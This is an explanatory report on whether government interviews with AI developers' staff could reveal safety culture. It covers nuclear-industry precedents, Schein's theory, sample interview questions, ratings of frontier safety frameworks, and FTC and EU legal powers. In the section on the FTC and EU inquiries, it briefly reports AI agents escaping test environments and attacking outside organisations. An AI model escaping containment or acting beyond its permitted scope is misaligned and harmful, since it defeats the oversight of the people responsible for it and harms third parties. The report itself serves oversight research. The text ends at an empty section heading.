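# Government interviews with AI developers' staff as evidence of safety culture

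## What is safety culture, and why would a government ask staff about it?

Safety culture is the shared values, assumptions and habits that determine how an organisation treats safety when it conflicts with other goals, such as meeting a deadline or a budget. The idea comes from nuclear power, and people have recently begun applying it to artificial intelligence. Some researchers have proposed that a US government agency regularly interview employees of frontier developers, the companies that train AI models at or near the highest current level of capability. The main purpose of the interviews is to detect threats early, but they could also show how a company treats safety in its daily work.

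### Where the idea comes from

The term "safety culture" dates from the aftermath of the Chernobyl reactor accident in 1986. A group of senior experts advising the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) reviewed the accident and concluded that formal procedures were not enough, and that a plant also had to create and maintain a "nuclear safety culture" (quoted in Alexander, 2004, *Safety Culture in the Nuclear Power Industry*, an MIT thesis). After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses and inspects the country's nuclear plants, had already decided that the main deficiencies in reactor safety were "not hardware problems, they are management problems".

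The experts first formally defined their phrase in the IAEA's *Safety Culture* (1991), as the "assembly of characteristics and attitudes" in organisations and individuals which ensures that plant safety issues get the attention they deserve "as an overriding priority". They added that good practices are not enough if people apply them mechanically. For example, a control room would fall short of this standard if its operators ticked every box without thinking about what each was for.

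The NRC's definition puts more weight on conflict between safety and other goals. In its *Final Safety Culture Policy Statement* (2011), safety culture means the core values and behaviours that result when leaders and individuals together commit themselves "to emphasize safety over competing goals". The last clause matters most because nearly any company will look after safety when it doesn't have to give up anything else, so an outsider learns little from watching it then. The statement also lists nine traits of a positive safety culture, each a pattern of thinking, feeling and behaving that should persist when production, schedule or cost conflicts with safety.

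| Trait | What the NRC looks for |
|---|---|
| Leadership safety values and actions | Leaders show their commitment to safety in what they decide and do |
| Problem identification and resolution | People find safety problems promptly, evaluate them fully and correct them in proportion to their significance |
| Personal accountability | Everyone takes personal responsibility for safety |
| Work processes | People plan and control their work so that safety holds |
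| Continuous learning | The organisation seeks out ways to learn about safety |
| Environment for raising concerns | Staff feel free to raise concerns without fear of retaliation or harassment |
| Effective safety communication | Communication keeps its focus on safety |
| Respectful work environment | Trust and respect run through the organisation |
| Questioning attitude | Individuals resist complacency and keep challenging existing conditions, so as to catch discrepancies before they lead to error |

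*Development and Implementation of the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's Safety Culture Policy*, by Piccone and Flannery, describes a February 2010 workshop at which sixteen panellists agreed on the definition of safety culture and the first eight traits on the NRC's list. The panellists included reactor operators, medical and industrial users of radioactive material, a Native American tribe and members of the public. An industry body's survey research later supported the traits, and the NRC added the ninth to address complacency. The list therefore came from negotiation, with some survey evidence to support it, rather than from a theory of accidents.

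The NRC's insistence that staff must feel free to speak dates back to an earlier policy, which it issued in 1996 after whistleblowers at the Millstone nuclear plant in Connecticut suffered retaliation, according to the NRC's *Safety Culture Policy Statement* web page.

The April 2025 procedure that NRC inspectors now follow when they assess a troubled plant includes a tenth trait, decision making. People must establish that an action is safe before they go ahead, and the lack of proof that it is unsafe is not enough. Of all the traits, this one applies most directly to AI, where somebody has to decide whether an ambiguous test result counts for or against safety.

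### Schein's three levels

Edgar Schein, an organisational psychologist at MIT, gave a widely used account of why an outsider cannot see whether a company has such traits just by visiting. *Organizational Culture* (Schein, 1990) distinguishes three levels at which culture appears.

Artefacts are what a visitor can see, hear or collect, such as the office layout, dress code, records, products and public statements. At a frontier developer, the obvious artefact is the safety framework, a published document that sets out which risks the company tests for and what it will do when a model crosses a threshold. Artefacts of this kind are easy to obtain and hard to interpret, as Schein warned in an earlier working paper, *Organizational Culture* (1983). Two developers could publish nearly identical frameworks, one because its engineers work by it every week and the other because its competitors had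 published one.

The next level is stated values, the reasons people give for what they do. "Safety comes first here" is an example. The person who says it may be sincere, but Schein points out that stated values also include the reasons people would like to have and rationalisations for what they have already done.

The deepest level consists of assumptions that members of the group no longer notice. According to Schein, an assumption usually starts as a value that the group acts on. After this has worked enough times, members stop debating the value and are no longer aware of it.

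Suppose a test for dangerous capabilities returns a worrying result the day before a launch. At one company everybody assumes the launch will be delayed, while at another everybody assumes the date is fixed and starts by looking for a flaw in the test. Both companies may have the same framework, and staff at both may say that safety comes first. Schein suggests that outsiders can tell they have hit an assumption when people refuse to discuss it or treat them as ignorant or insane for bringing it up. An engineer who is baffled by the question "could you have delayed the launch?" has therefore given a useful answer, whether the engineer thinks the answer is obviously yes or obviously no.

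In *National and Occupational Culture Factors in Safety Culture*, a paper drafted for an IAEA meeting, Schein (2014) gives his favourite illustration, which is about teamwork rather than safety. Most American organisations, he observes, praise teamwork but reward individuals. Asking why brings out the deeper belief that only an individual can really be accountable for anything.

Safety climate is different from safety culture, and shallower. It is what staff say they perceive of safety priorities at one moment, and researchers usually measure it by questionnaire. If nine in ten employees agree this week that their managers care about safety, that is a finding about climate. A round of layoffs could halve the figure by next month without changing anyone's assumptions about launch dates. Schein treats climate as a surface manifestation of culture, and he doubts that a questionnaire can reach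 much deeper, because whoever writes it has to choose which dimensions to measure before finding out which ones matter in that organisation.

### Why written policy cannot settle the matter

A government can't learn an organisation's safety culture just by reading its safety framework, because culture is more than what the organisation writes down. In its procedure, the NRC defines norms as an organisation's underlying and usually unwritten rules for behaviour, and tells assessors that these "may or may not coincide" with its stated policies. The IAEA experts had met the same difficulty, as they expected anyone in the nuclear business who read their account of good safety culture to reply that they already did this.

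*Safety Culture Oversight* (Bernard, 2018) reproduces an inspector's note about an alarm that went off in a control room during a visit. The operator cleared it at once without checking the alarm card and said that maintenance work had set it off. He could not say how the two were connected, and his explanation did not hold up when the inspector looked into it. A review of documents would have shown that the alarm card existed, but not that the operator had failed to check it.

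In another of Bernard's cases, a tank stood at 86 per cent when the written limit was 80. The operator in charge said he rarely looked at that reading because it was not in his procedure. The inspector could see the number on the dial, but had to ask why nobody had reacted to it.

The basic reason for a government to talk to staff is that an organisation's unwritten rules exist mainly in the heads and habits of the people who follow them. One person's account is only an opinion, so the NRC looks for attitudes and perceptions that a large proportion of members share, because these become a social fact that can shape what each member does next.

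The usual tool is the semi-structured interview, in which the interviewer has a fixed list of topics and may follow up freely. Schein describes how a consultant colleague interviewed groups of manual workers. He first asks them for some important rules about their work. Then he picks a rule and asks whether it is ever acceptable to break it, and they always give examples. Then he asks why it is acceptable in that situation. Schein holds that the third question is the one that exposes the culture. Utility workers in New York explained that they took off their safety glasses in manholes on hot days because the lenses steamed up and they could not see what they were doing. No fixed questionnaire would have included a question about that. An interviewer could ask the same three questions of the people who run safety tests at an AI company.

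In Schein's scheme, open-ended interviews are good at reaching the middle level of culture, which is what people feel, think and say they value. To uncover assumptions, he wants longer observation, more pointed questions and insiders willing to examine themselves. A visiting official with an hour and a list of topics may not uncover those assumptions.

Three terms from research methods are needed to judge what such an official brings back.

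- Reliability is the degree to which different assessors, or the same assessor on another day, would reach the same result.
- Validity is whether the assessment measures what it claims to measure, here safety culture and not politeness or morale.
- Triangulation is checking a finding from one source against independent sources such as records, observation or surveys.

The NRC uses "valid" more loosely. It counts an insight as valid when several methods of gathering information give consistent results, which is closer to triangulation. The difference matters because an interview and a questionnaire can agree perfectly when the same wish to please has shaped the answers to both.

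### Is there anything there to measure?

Many people, including some experts, doubt that "safety culture" is definite enough to measure, let alone regulate. One reason for doubt is that the term has no agreed definition. The IAEA experts conceded in 1991 that there was no consensus on its meaning. RSSB, Britain's rail safety body, still finds no universal definition or model, and its *What is safety culture?* page lists candidates that range from "the way we do things around here" to "a safety ethic". The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), Britain's nuclear regulator, explains in *Safety culture assessment and improvement* (2025) why it thinks many published definitions, including the IAEA's, leave out essential elements.

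The measurements also have problems. Alexander notes that the 1991 report assumed, without offering evidence, that intangible attitudes lead to tangible signs. It listed 143 questions for evaluating a safety culture but gave no rule for deciding whether the answers were acceptable. The follow-up guidelines also lacked such a rule, and told review teams to avoid any suggestion of grading. More recently, ONR has cautioned its inspectors that surveys based on the IAEA's model may lack validity, because researchers found that several of the model's attributes do not relate to the dimensions they are grouped under.

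Schein goes further, arguing that culture belongs to a group and that "safety" is not a group. Executives, engineers and operators within one company each have their own assumptions about safety, so it is dubious to attribute a single set to the whole organisation. He found the usual lists of safety culture factors too general to help him, and concluded that there is no ideal safety culture. In his 1990 article, he also warns that an organisation with frequent turnover or little common history may have no overarching culture at all, which is relevant to young companies that hire quickly.

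Regulators have been wary for a more practical reason. Their job is to enforce safety requirements, and an inquiry into culture soon becomes an inquiry into how managers manage. The NRC issued its 2011 text as a non-binding policy statement and said in it that it would not "monitor or trend values". Lochbaum (2014), in *NRC and Safety Culture*, on the blog of the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group, wrote mockingly that the NRC was on record that positive safety cultures are "swell" but had done nothing to require them. Unlike the sceptics, he thinks safety culture is real enough to mandate.

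Defenders reply, first, that an assessor can detect attitudes by observing their consequences, as the inspector did with the unresolved question about the alarm. The NRC also takes this view. It leaves values to the companies but monitors their performance, and it treats poor performance as a possible sign of problems in the culture.

They also point to the record of accidents. ONR considers the investigations of Three Mile Island, Chernobyl, Fukushima and Davis-Besse, an American plant where the reactor vessel head degraded, to be compelling evidence that safety culture matters. A sceptic might fairly be a little careful with that argument if it stood alone, because an investigator who already knows that a plant failed will easily find bad attitudes there. Accident reports can show that safety culture was weak where things went wrong, but not how often it was just as weak where nothing went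 wrong.

The better reply to the charge that safety culture is vague is to find a better way to measure it, and ONR has tried. It commissioned a new model and questionnaire with the participation of all 17 organisations that then ran licensed nuclear sites in Great Britain, and it encourages companies to use them but does not require it. ONR also accepts that a model developed in one industry or country may not hold in another, so neither the British nuclear questionnaire nor the NRC's list of traits is a ready-made test for an AI company.

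How much the dispute matters depends on what a government wants to know. An official who wants one grade for a whole company needs it to have the single, measurable culture that Schein doubted. A government assumes much less if it asks whether the people who test a model expect a bad result to delay its release, and whether the people who set the release date expect the same. Schein's scepticism doesn't rule out that sort of question, and he spent much of his 2014 paper recommending it.

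## What could interviews reveal that documents and model tests do not?

Akash Wasil, a researcher at Georgetown University, proposed regular government interviews in a set of 2024 papers with various co-authors. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) makes them the first of its ten recommendations for detecting and responding to national security threats from AI. It refers readers to a companion paper on the interviews themselves, *Understanding frontier AI capabilities and risks through semi-structured interviews* (Wasil, Berglund, Reed, Plueckebaum and Smith, 2024).

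Officials from a US government agency would talk to researchers at the top three to five developers regularly, perhaps monthly. The agency might be the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency or the US AI Safety Institute, which has since become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The officials would ask which abilities of the company's models are most impressive, which look most worrying for national security, and how much AI is speeding up the company's own research. They would also ask about the company's safety plans and safety culture.

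The authors favor interviewing staff because the people who work on a new model are often the first to notice what it can do and what might go wrong with it. They illustrate this with invented emergencies. In one, a company uses its newest model to automate much of its own research. The safety team asks for a slowdown, and the leadership refuses because it fears that a less careful competitor will overtake it. A few employees are alarmed but don't know whom in government to contact. In another, a company is about to publish a model's weights, the learned parameters that let anyone run and modify it. Some of its scientists worry that people will get around the safeguards meant to stop the model from helping with biological weapons. Other scientists disagree, and the executives side with them.

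The paper proposes interviewing staff to detect both emergencies. For a third, the theft of a model's weights by a foreign state, it proposes ordinary intelligence work, presumably because employees know little about what a foreign state is planning.

In both invented cases, the government doesn't know about a disagreement inside the company or how the leadership settled it, and no test of the model would reveal either. The cases illustrate the kind of fact an interview might uncover. They can't show that interviews would work, since whoever writes such a case can make sure that some employee knows the crucial fact and is willing to tell it.

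### What tests and written reports leave out

*Affirmative safety* (Wasil, Clymer and colleagues, 2024) argues that a developer should have to show regulators that it is keeping particular risks below a set level, for example 1 in 100,000 for AI-enabled biological weapons. Most of the evidence it proposes is technical, and concerns the model's outputs, internal workings or training. But it also calls for evidence about the organisation, including its information security, ability to respond to an emergency and safety culture.

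Suppose testers spend a week trying to get a model to help make a pathogen, and it gives them nothing useful. A regulator can learn about the model from this test, but not about what the company would have done if the model had helped. That matters because the company's next model may help.

The same authors suggest that regulators could require a sufficiently high score on an independent assessment of safety culture. This very ambitious use of interviews assumes that a company has one culture to score, which Schein doubts. The authors' list of what international assessors examine at nuclear sites is a better starting point, because it divides the subject into smaller matters such as safety training, systems for reporting risks, whether employees understand the risks, and how much the organisation spends on safety.

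Companies can also report to a government in writing. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI required developers of the most powerful models to report the results of their safety tests, until President Trump revoked it in January 2025. In the emergency paper, Wasil and colleagues pointed out that the order did not require developers to tell anyone about a worrying ability they happened to discover during development rather than through a formal safety test.

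Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, proposed that developers report near misses as well as actual harms, along with the circumstances in which their internal safety procedures had not worked or they had not adopted them. A government that could trust such reports would learn a good deal about safety culture without interviewing anyone.

Before an incident reaches a company's report, somebody must notice it, think it worth mentioning, and get it past managers and probably lawyers. A weak safety culture interferes at each step, so the companies with the most incidents may well report the fewest. An interviewer can talk directly to the person who noticed the incident.

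Technical detail is more likely to be right in a written report than in an interview, and a regulator can hold the company to what it wrote. Kolt and colleagues expect officials to ask the developer follow-up questions about design decisions and organisational processes, and an interview is an obvious way to do that.

### Eight things to ask about

Interviewers usually learn more by asking about past events than about attitudes. A question like "Does your company put safety first?" tends to elicit what Schein would call a stated value. If interviewers instead ask "What did your team drop before the last launch?", the employee has to recall a particular event and may mention dates, names and documents that an official can look up. The questions in the table illustrate this approach and do not come from any agency's list.

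| Subject | Sample question | An informative answer | A record that could confirm it |
|---|---|---|---|
| What happens to concerns | When did you or a colleague last object to something on safety grounds, and what happened next? | "I told the head of testing, she reran the test, and we launched four days late" | Messages, meeting minutes and the two sets of test results |
| Who can stop work | Who last halted a training run or held back a release, and how? | "The engineer on duty paused it overnight and explained in the morning" | Training logs and approval records |
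| What gives way under deadline | What did your team plan to do before the last launch but leave out? | "We ran three of the five tests and did the others afterwards" | The original test plan, set beside the dated results |
| Normal workarounds | Which required step did you last skip or do late? | "We all sign the checklist after launch, because the form takes a day" | Time stamps on the sign-offs |
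| Use of the safety framework | When did the framework last change what you did? | "A score came close to the threshold, so I called in a second team" or "I've never needed to open it" | Test reports and records of who was consulted |
| Resources | What was the last safety test you could not run for lack of people or computing time? | "We asked for a week on the cluster and got a day" | Requests for computing time and the replies |
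| Differences between groups | To managers and testers separately: how did the company decide to release the last model? | Managers describe a debate, while testers learned the date from a calendar | Meeting invitations and minutes |
| Near misses | When did something last go wrong that could have been serious? | "Our monitoring was off for a weekend, and we fixed it without filing anything" | System logs, set beside the incident register |

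What happened to employees' concerns matters more than how many they raised. A team where nobody has objected for a year may have had nothing to object to, or its members may have given up on objecting. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the published frameworks of twelve AI companies for SaferAI, an organisation that rates developers' risk management. Seven of the twelve scored 10 per cent or less for having people whose role is to push back on management decisions. OpenAI's framework did let employees request summaries of test results. An interviewer could ask whether anyone has made such a request, what they received, and what they did if the summary worried them.

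Companies' documents score better on the power to stop a training run or release. Ten of the twelve companies scored 50 per cent or more for defining how they decide whether to go ahead. But Stelling and colleagues also found that companies often reserve discretion over big steps such as pausing development, and that it is unclear who has the final decision or a veto. Anthropic's framework of May 2025, for example, gave a Responsible Scaling Officer the job of approving relevant training and deployment decisions. An interviewer could ask whether the officer has ever refused, and whether the refusal stood. If nobody has ever used a power to stop, the power may still be real, because there may have been no occasion to use it. In that case the interviewer can ask about the closest call, and whether anyone considered stopping.

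When a team runs short of time before a launch, it has to give something up, such as the launch date, some features, some testing or the testers' weekends. If staff describe three launches in which the date never moved and testing shrank each time, the interviewer learns that the company treats the date as fixed. One such launch is much weaker evidence, because the dropped tests may have been unnecessary.

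Workarounds are harder to find because the people who use them stop thinking of them as departures from the rules. *Affirmative safety* quotes the physicist Richard Feynman on the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. Hot gas had damaged seals on earlier shuttle flights, which the design did not allow for, but the flights continued. Feynman wrote that the fact that this danger had not led to a catastrophe before was "no guarantee that it will not the next time". At an AI company, the equivalent might be an alarm that goes off in every training run and that engineers have learned to dismiss. The alarm would be in the logs, but an official would be unlikely to know to look for it until an engineer mentioned it.

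*From Frontier to Shadow AI* (2026) reports interviews with executives and senior managers at organisations that run critical infrastructure about "shadow AI", meaning AI tools that staff use informally or without approval. The researchers chose interviews because they thought logs, surveys and incident data alone could not show the practice properly, but that reasoning is not evidence that interviews reveal more. Some of the interviewees responsible for managing the problem could report only what they suspected. At an AI developer, it would make more sense to start with the engineers who take the shortcuts.

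Staff can fail to follow the safety framework because they don't know what is in it, or because they know and do something else. The company can fix the first problem with training, but the second raises the question of who allowed it. Outsiders occasionally spot a departure without help from staff. Stelling and colleagues note that xAI released its Grok 4 model without a model card, the usual document describing a model and its test results, although it had committed to sharing such results. Most commitments are harder to check from outside. *Frontier AI Risk Assessment* (Simkin, Pope and colleagues, 2025), the framework of the chip maker NVIDIA, states that regular safety drills ensure that emergency plans are properly tested. An interviewer could ask an engineer when the last drill took place and what went wrong in it. If the engineer has never heard of a drill, that is worth pursuing,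 though the drills may involve another team.

The gap between a good practice and its use is not unique to one company. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) treats poor implementation as a separate class of problem, one that can arise even where people appear to agree on what to do. The gap can also lead to fines under a California law, SB-53, which allows penalties of up to $1 million when a large developer violates its own framework, although it remains unclear what counts as a violation.

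Nearly every team wants more people and computing time, so a safety researcher's general complaint about resources is weak evidence. Interviewers can learn more by asking about a particular request that the company refused, and what it used the computing time for instead. The refusal is evidence of the company's priorities if a product team got the same machines that week, but not if the machines were down.

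Interviewers can find differences between groups of staff only if they speak to several groups and keep their answers separate. Averaging the answers would hide these differences, which are the most useful finding. Suppose the managers at a developer all say that a bad test result would delay a launch, and the testers all say it wouldn't. The agency then knows that one group is wrong about its own company, but not which one. Part of the difference may have an innocent explanation. For example, the testers may have missed the meeting where managers agreed to wait. The minutes of that meeting would help the agency check this.

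Interviews have the clearest advantage over public sources in revealing near misses. The AI Incident Database, a public collection, held more than 2,000 reports when Kolt and colleagues wrote, but it covers tangible harms from AI systems already in use. A failure that a developer catches before release harms nobody outside the company, so outsiders don't report it. Interviews can reveal some of these cases, but they can't establish how often they happen. Ranking companies by the number of near misses their staff describe would also be a mistake, because staff who search more thoroughly for problems will find more near misses.

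### What staff see and what they infer

An employee may tell an interviewer, "I sent my manager a memo about the test result on Tuesday, and we released the model on Thursday," and then add, "They don't care about safety, they only wanted to beat the competition." The first statement describes events the employee witnessed, on dates that someone can check, while the second is a theory about what other people were thinking.

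The theory may be right, but the manager may also have shown the memo to another team, which repeated the test on Wednesday and found a mistake in it. In the first of Wasil's invented emergencies, the safety team knows that the leadership refused to slow down and what reason it gave. The team can only guess whether fear of a less careful rival was the real reason or a convenient one.

Secondhand accounts fall between these two. If an employee says, "My colleague told me that the chief executive overruled the testers," that is a good reason to interview the colleague. If the colleague has already told the same story, the employee's account shouldn't count as corroboration. This problem is common in large projects, because few people see a decision from beginning to end and the rest piece it together from gossip.

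When an employee offers a motive for a decision at the company, the interviewer can ask what the employee saw or heard that suggested it. The employee may describe an event that belongs in the notes, such as a manager asking the testers to soften a report, or may have only a general impression of the company.

Staff's beliefs about leaders' motives are still worth recording, because people act on them. If testers are convinced that no result will ever delay a launch, they may stop looking hard for bad results, which does damage even if the leaders would have waited. The belief is then good evidence about the testers' working conditions but weak evidence about the leaders. An assessor who confuses the two could accuse executives of recklessness when they had only failed to explain a decision.

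### How far do ratings based on documents get?

Stelling and colleagues tried to rate culture from documents. Some of their 65 criteria covered "risk culture", by which they mean the tone that leaders set, staff awareness of risk, and whether people speak up. NVIDIA scored highest, with 75 per cent. Anthropic and xAI got 50 per cent each, and eight of the twelve companies got 10 per cent or less.

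NVIDIA's top score for risk culture is surprising, since its overall score was only 16 per cent, slightly below the median of 18. It earned the high mark for its framework's wording about making awareness of risk part of daily work. On the rating scale, 75 per cent means that a document covers a subject well and in substantial detail. Yet Simkin and colleagues wrote in the same framework, which applied from August 2025, that NVIDIA was not developing any frontier models at the time.

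The raters set out to score what companies commit to in their frameworks. They warn that a company may do more than it publishes or may not do what it promised, and they don't judge whether the processes it describes are any good. Their method can therefore underrate a careful company that publishes little, or overrate a careless one whose framework is well written. They say that outsiders can't tell these cases apart without independent auditing.

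Other raters using other evidence have reached quite different results. Stelling and colleagues scored Meta at 21 per cent and Google DeepMind at 20. AI Lab Watch, which looks at safety practices beyond the frameworks, gave Google DeepMind the same 20 per cent but Meta only 5.

In the passage that the raters quote in their appendix, NVIDIA also recommends interviews with its own engineering teams. The company whose documents earned the top mark for risk culture thus regards talking to engineers as part of the work. But interviews that a company holds for its own purposes differ from interviews by a government, and a sentence recommending them doesn't prove that anyone has held them.

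A sceptic about interviews could make a good case for keeping the document ratings. The raters published a score, a reason and supporting quotations for each of 780 combinations of company and criterion, so anyone can check their work. No agency could be as open about confidential conversations. The ratings also make interviews better, because officials can ask about specific published commitments, such as a company's statement that it holds drills.

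European regulators rely on documents and the company's own inquiries. Under the EU's AI Act, developers of general-purpose models that pose systemic (very large-scale) risks can demonstrate compliance by signing a Code of Practice. Signatories must give the EU's AI Office a safety framework. The Code's chapter on safety and security, published in 2025, also asks them to promote a "healthy risk culture", so that the people responsible for managing systemic risks approach them in a reasoned and balanced way.

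The Code gives examples of signs of such a culture. Leaders explain the framework to staff, and staff can challenge decisions about systemic risk. The people who assess risks have enough independence and the right incentives to reach unbiased conclusions. Staff report concerns through internal channels, and the company acts on what they report. It tells workers each year about its whistleblower protection policy, and it doesn't retaliate against those who take well-founded concerns to the authorities.

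Another indicator is that, in anonymous surveys, staff say they are comfortable raising concerns, know how to do so and are familiar with the framework. This partly overlaps with the questions in the table, and anonymity may encourage people to be frank. But these surveys measure only safety climate, and would not reveal what happened to the last person who raised a concern.

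## Who can interview AI developers' staff, and would they speak candidly?

The regular, confidential interviews that Wasil and colleagues proposed do not yet have a clear legal basis. Neither California's SB-53 nor the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models give officials a right to interview a developer's ordinary staff. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, can compel people to testify, but only as part of an investigation, and witnesses can bring lawyers. Most other access depends on the developer's consent.

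| Route to staff | Can outsiders question ordinary employees? | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| FTC investigation | Yes, under compulsion | Questions must bear on unfair or deceptive practices |
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | No express power | Officials put their questions to the company |
| California's SB-53 | No right to hold routine interviews | Staff may take serious concerns to the attorney general |
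| New York's RAISE Act | Routine interviews are not among its main provisions | Developers report in writing, from January 2027 |
| UK AI Security Institute | Only by agreement | No legal power to insist |
| Embedded evaluators | Only on terms the developer accepts | The companies can withdraw their pledges |

### The FTC investigation

The FTC opened its investigation in the summer of 2026, according to CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks*. Both companies had reported that AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, had escaped from test environments and attacked outside organisations. The agency confirmed the investigation on 30 September. Technology executives had signed a self-regulation accord at the White House the day before, according to Ruberry's (2026) *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms*.

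In mid-October the FTC sent OpenAI and Anthropic demands, each about 50 pages long, for documents on security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies. Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* reported an unnamed source's claim that the agency also planned to take testimony from both companies' top executives. On 26 October the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives (Curi, 2026, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*). A spokesperson told Curi that individuals at other AI companies had also received demands, but didn't name the companies. As of 4 November, the FTC had not named the Anthropic executives, given a date for their testimony or announced formal action against either company, according to Infobae's *Directivos de Anthropic van a declarar en investigación sobre la seguridad* (2026).

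Executives can explain why they approved a launch, but they are much less able to say whether their testers expect a bad result to delay a launch. The FTC could question testers too, because its governing statute lets it demand oral testimony from anyone who may have relevant information.

The FTC's mandate limits what it can ask. Suppose a company advertised a model as thoroughly tested after its staff had dropped two of five planned tests. The FTC could ask about the missing tests, because customers may have relied on the advertisement. It would have a weaker reason to ask about a model that the company used only internally and never mentioned to the public, even if that model were more dangerous.

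Infobae reports that the investigation also covers METR, an independent research group that both companies had used to analyse incidents. Engineers interviewed by a private evaluator can't assume that what they say will stay with the evaluator, because a private group has to answer a valid legal demand just as a company does.

### What European officials can ask for

Under Article 91 of the AI Act, the European Commission can require the provider of a general-purpose model to hand over documents and other information that show whether it is complying. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes these requests as legally binding. Authorised lawyers may answer on the provider's behalf, though the provider remains responsible for the answers. If the answers are insufficient, the Commission's AI Office can evaluate the model under Article 92.

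The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets officials or the experts they appoint request access to a model's weights, source code and hosting infrastructure during an evaluation. They can request every level of access that the company gives its own employees, but the regulation has no provision for interviewing those employees.

The nearest thing to an interview is a "structured dialogue", which the regulation lists as a possible step in an investigation. Article 92 lets the AI Office use one to learn about a provider's internal testing, safeguards and procedures. Those are good subjects for an inquiry into safety culture, but the dialogue is with the company, which presumably decides who attends.

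Other EU technology laws provide for interviews. Under the Digital Services Act, which covers online platforms, the Commission may interview anyone who consents and may record the conversation, according to Prighter's *Chapter 4 (Art. 49 — 88)*. The Digital Markets Act has a similar article, reproduced in Hannes Snellman's *Chapter V*. Officials could presumably still invite an AI engineer to talk, but neither side would have a procedure to rely on. The AI Act's rules for finished AI systems may allow more than its rules for models, since a 2025 working paper of the Council of the EU mentions on-site investigations.

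The AI Office sent its first requests for information in late August 2026. It later found that the documents OpenAI and Anthropic had volunteered about the summer's incidents were insufficient, according to a Euronews report relayed in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026). In November it sent the two companies further questions. Henna Virkkunen, the responsible commissioner, said that Brussels had learned of some incidents from the press and that companies sometimes did not know what their own agents were doing, as ECO reported in *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026).

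Interviews can't uncover what nobody at the company has noticed, except by revealing that nobody was looking.

Some legal experts argue that the AI Act doesn't apply to models still in testing, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*. A Commission official replied that the Commission would not apply the rules during testing, but that they would apply if a model escaped and affected the EU market. On that reading, much of what an interviewer would want to ask about happens before the Act applies, because testing is when a company has to choose between keeping to its schedule and responding to a worrying result.

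So far the Commission has only asked for information. Bloomberg's sources said formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic could begin in December 2026 or January 2027, according to Newsit's *Η Κομισιόν βάζει στο «στόχαστρο» OpenAI και Anthropic για κυβερνοεπιθέσεις*.

### State laws and voluntary access

California's SB-53 relies mainly on written disclosure. Large developers must publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally within 15 days. The attorney general can subpoena witnesses when investigating a suspected violation, as under other Californian laws, but SB-53 does not provide for routine interviews. New York's RAISE Act also relies on published frameworks and on incident reports due within 72 hours, and it places an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services.

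The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, has no legal power to enter a developer's premises or question its staff. It works through agreements with companies, as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation largely does in the United States. Their testers naturally talk to the developers' technical staff about how to run the models. But both agencies depend on the companies' goodwill, which gives them a reason not to extend these conversations into interviews about what happens when a model fails a test.

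Embedded evaluators are outside assessors who work inside a developer with continuing access to its staff and systems. In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed his company to accepting them, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would match the commitment. An evaluator who spends months at the company could learn things a visiting official would miss, such as which alarms people ignore. But evaluators need to stay on good terms with the people they assess, and some may hope to work for the company later.

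Uuk (2026) asked the Commission to bar its appointed experts from working for model providers for 12 months after an evaluation. He made the request in *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings*, written for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks. Under the final regulation, the Commission is to consider an expert's contracts with providers over at least the previous 12 months, but the regulation does not bar later employment.

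### Why staff might hold back or exaggerate

Employees of a frontier developer often hold shares in it. Anthropic applied to list its shares on the day the FTC demanded testimony from its executives, and it warned investors that the investigation could bring significant costs and changes to its models. An engineer with shares could reasonably expect that a damaging answer would cost them and their colleagues money.

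Contracts have also discouraged staff from talking. In May 2024 Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign agreements never to criticise the company, and that those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who refused, said the shares made up about 85 per cent of his family's net worth. Altman said OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested shares. The company released former staff from the terms. In July 2024 Anthropic acknowledged that some of its severance agreements had included non-disparagement clauses and said it would not enforce them.

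These episodes concerned departing employees, and the companies have since backed down. But employees who remember them may still assume that speaking to an official is risky, whatever their contract says. Confidentiality agreements add to the uncertainty, because few engineers are experts on which disclosures the law protects.

Managers can retaliate without firing someone, for example by leaving them out of the next important project and giving no reason. Employees on work visas risk more, because losing the job can mean having to leave the country. Loyalty can also keep employees silent. Many people join a developer because they believe it is more careful than its rivals, and they may fear that an honest account of its faults will help a worse company.

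Promising to remove names does little to protect staff on small teams. If an official's report criticises a test that four people ran, their manager will know the source is probably one of them. Even without the report, the manager may be able to identify interviewees from a shared calendar that shows who was away for an hour on the day the officials came. In a technical evaluation, the European Commission can require a provider to switch off logs that would record what the evaluators do. Interviewers would need a similar precaution, such as meeting staff away from the office or interviewing so many people that attendance reveals nothing.

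Some employees have reasons to make things sound worse than they are. They may resent losing a promotion, or believe that the whole industry should stop and see the interview as a chance to persuade the government. Safety and product teams compete for computing time, so each gains if an official concludes that the other has too much. Staff can also exaggerate how capable their models are, out of pride or because they spend too much time with people who talk only about AI.

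An employee's statement can be true even if she has a motive for making it. For example, she may resent the company because it punished her for an accurate warning. Self-selection is a more serious problem than motive. If officials rely on volunteers, they will probably hear too much from the angriest and most loyal employees, so they should choose whom to invite.

### What research on candour has found

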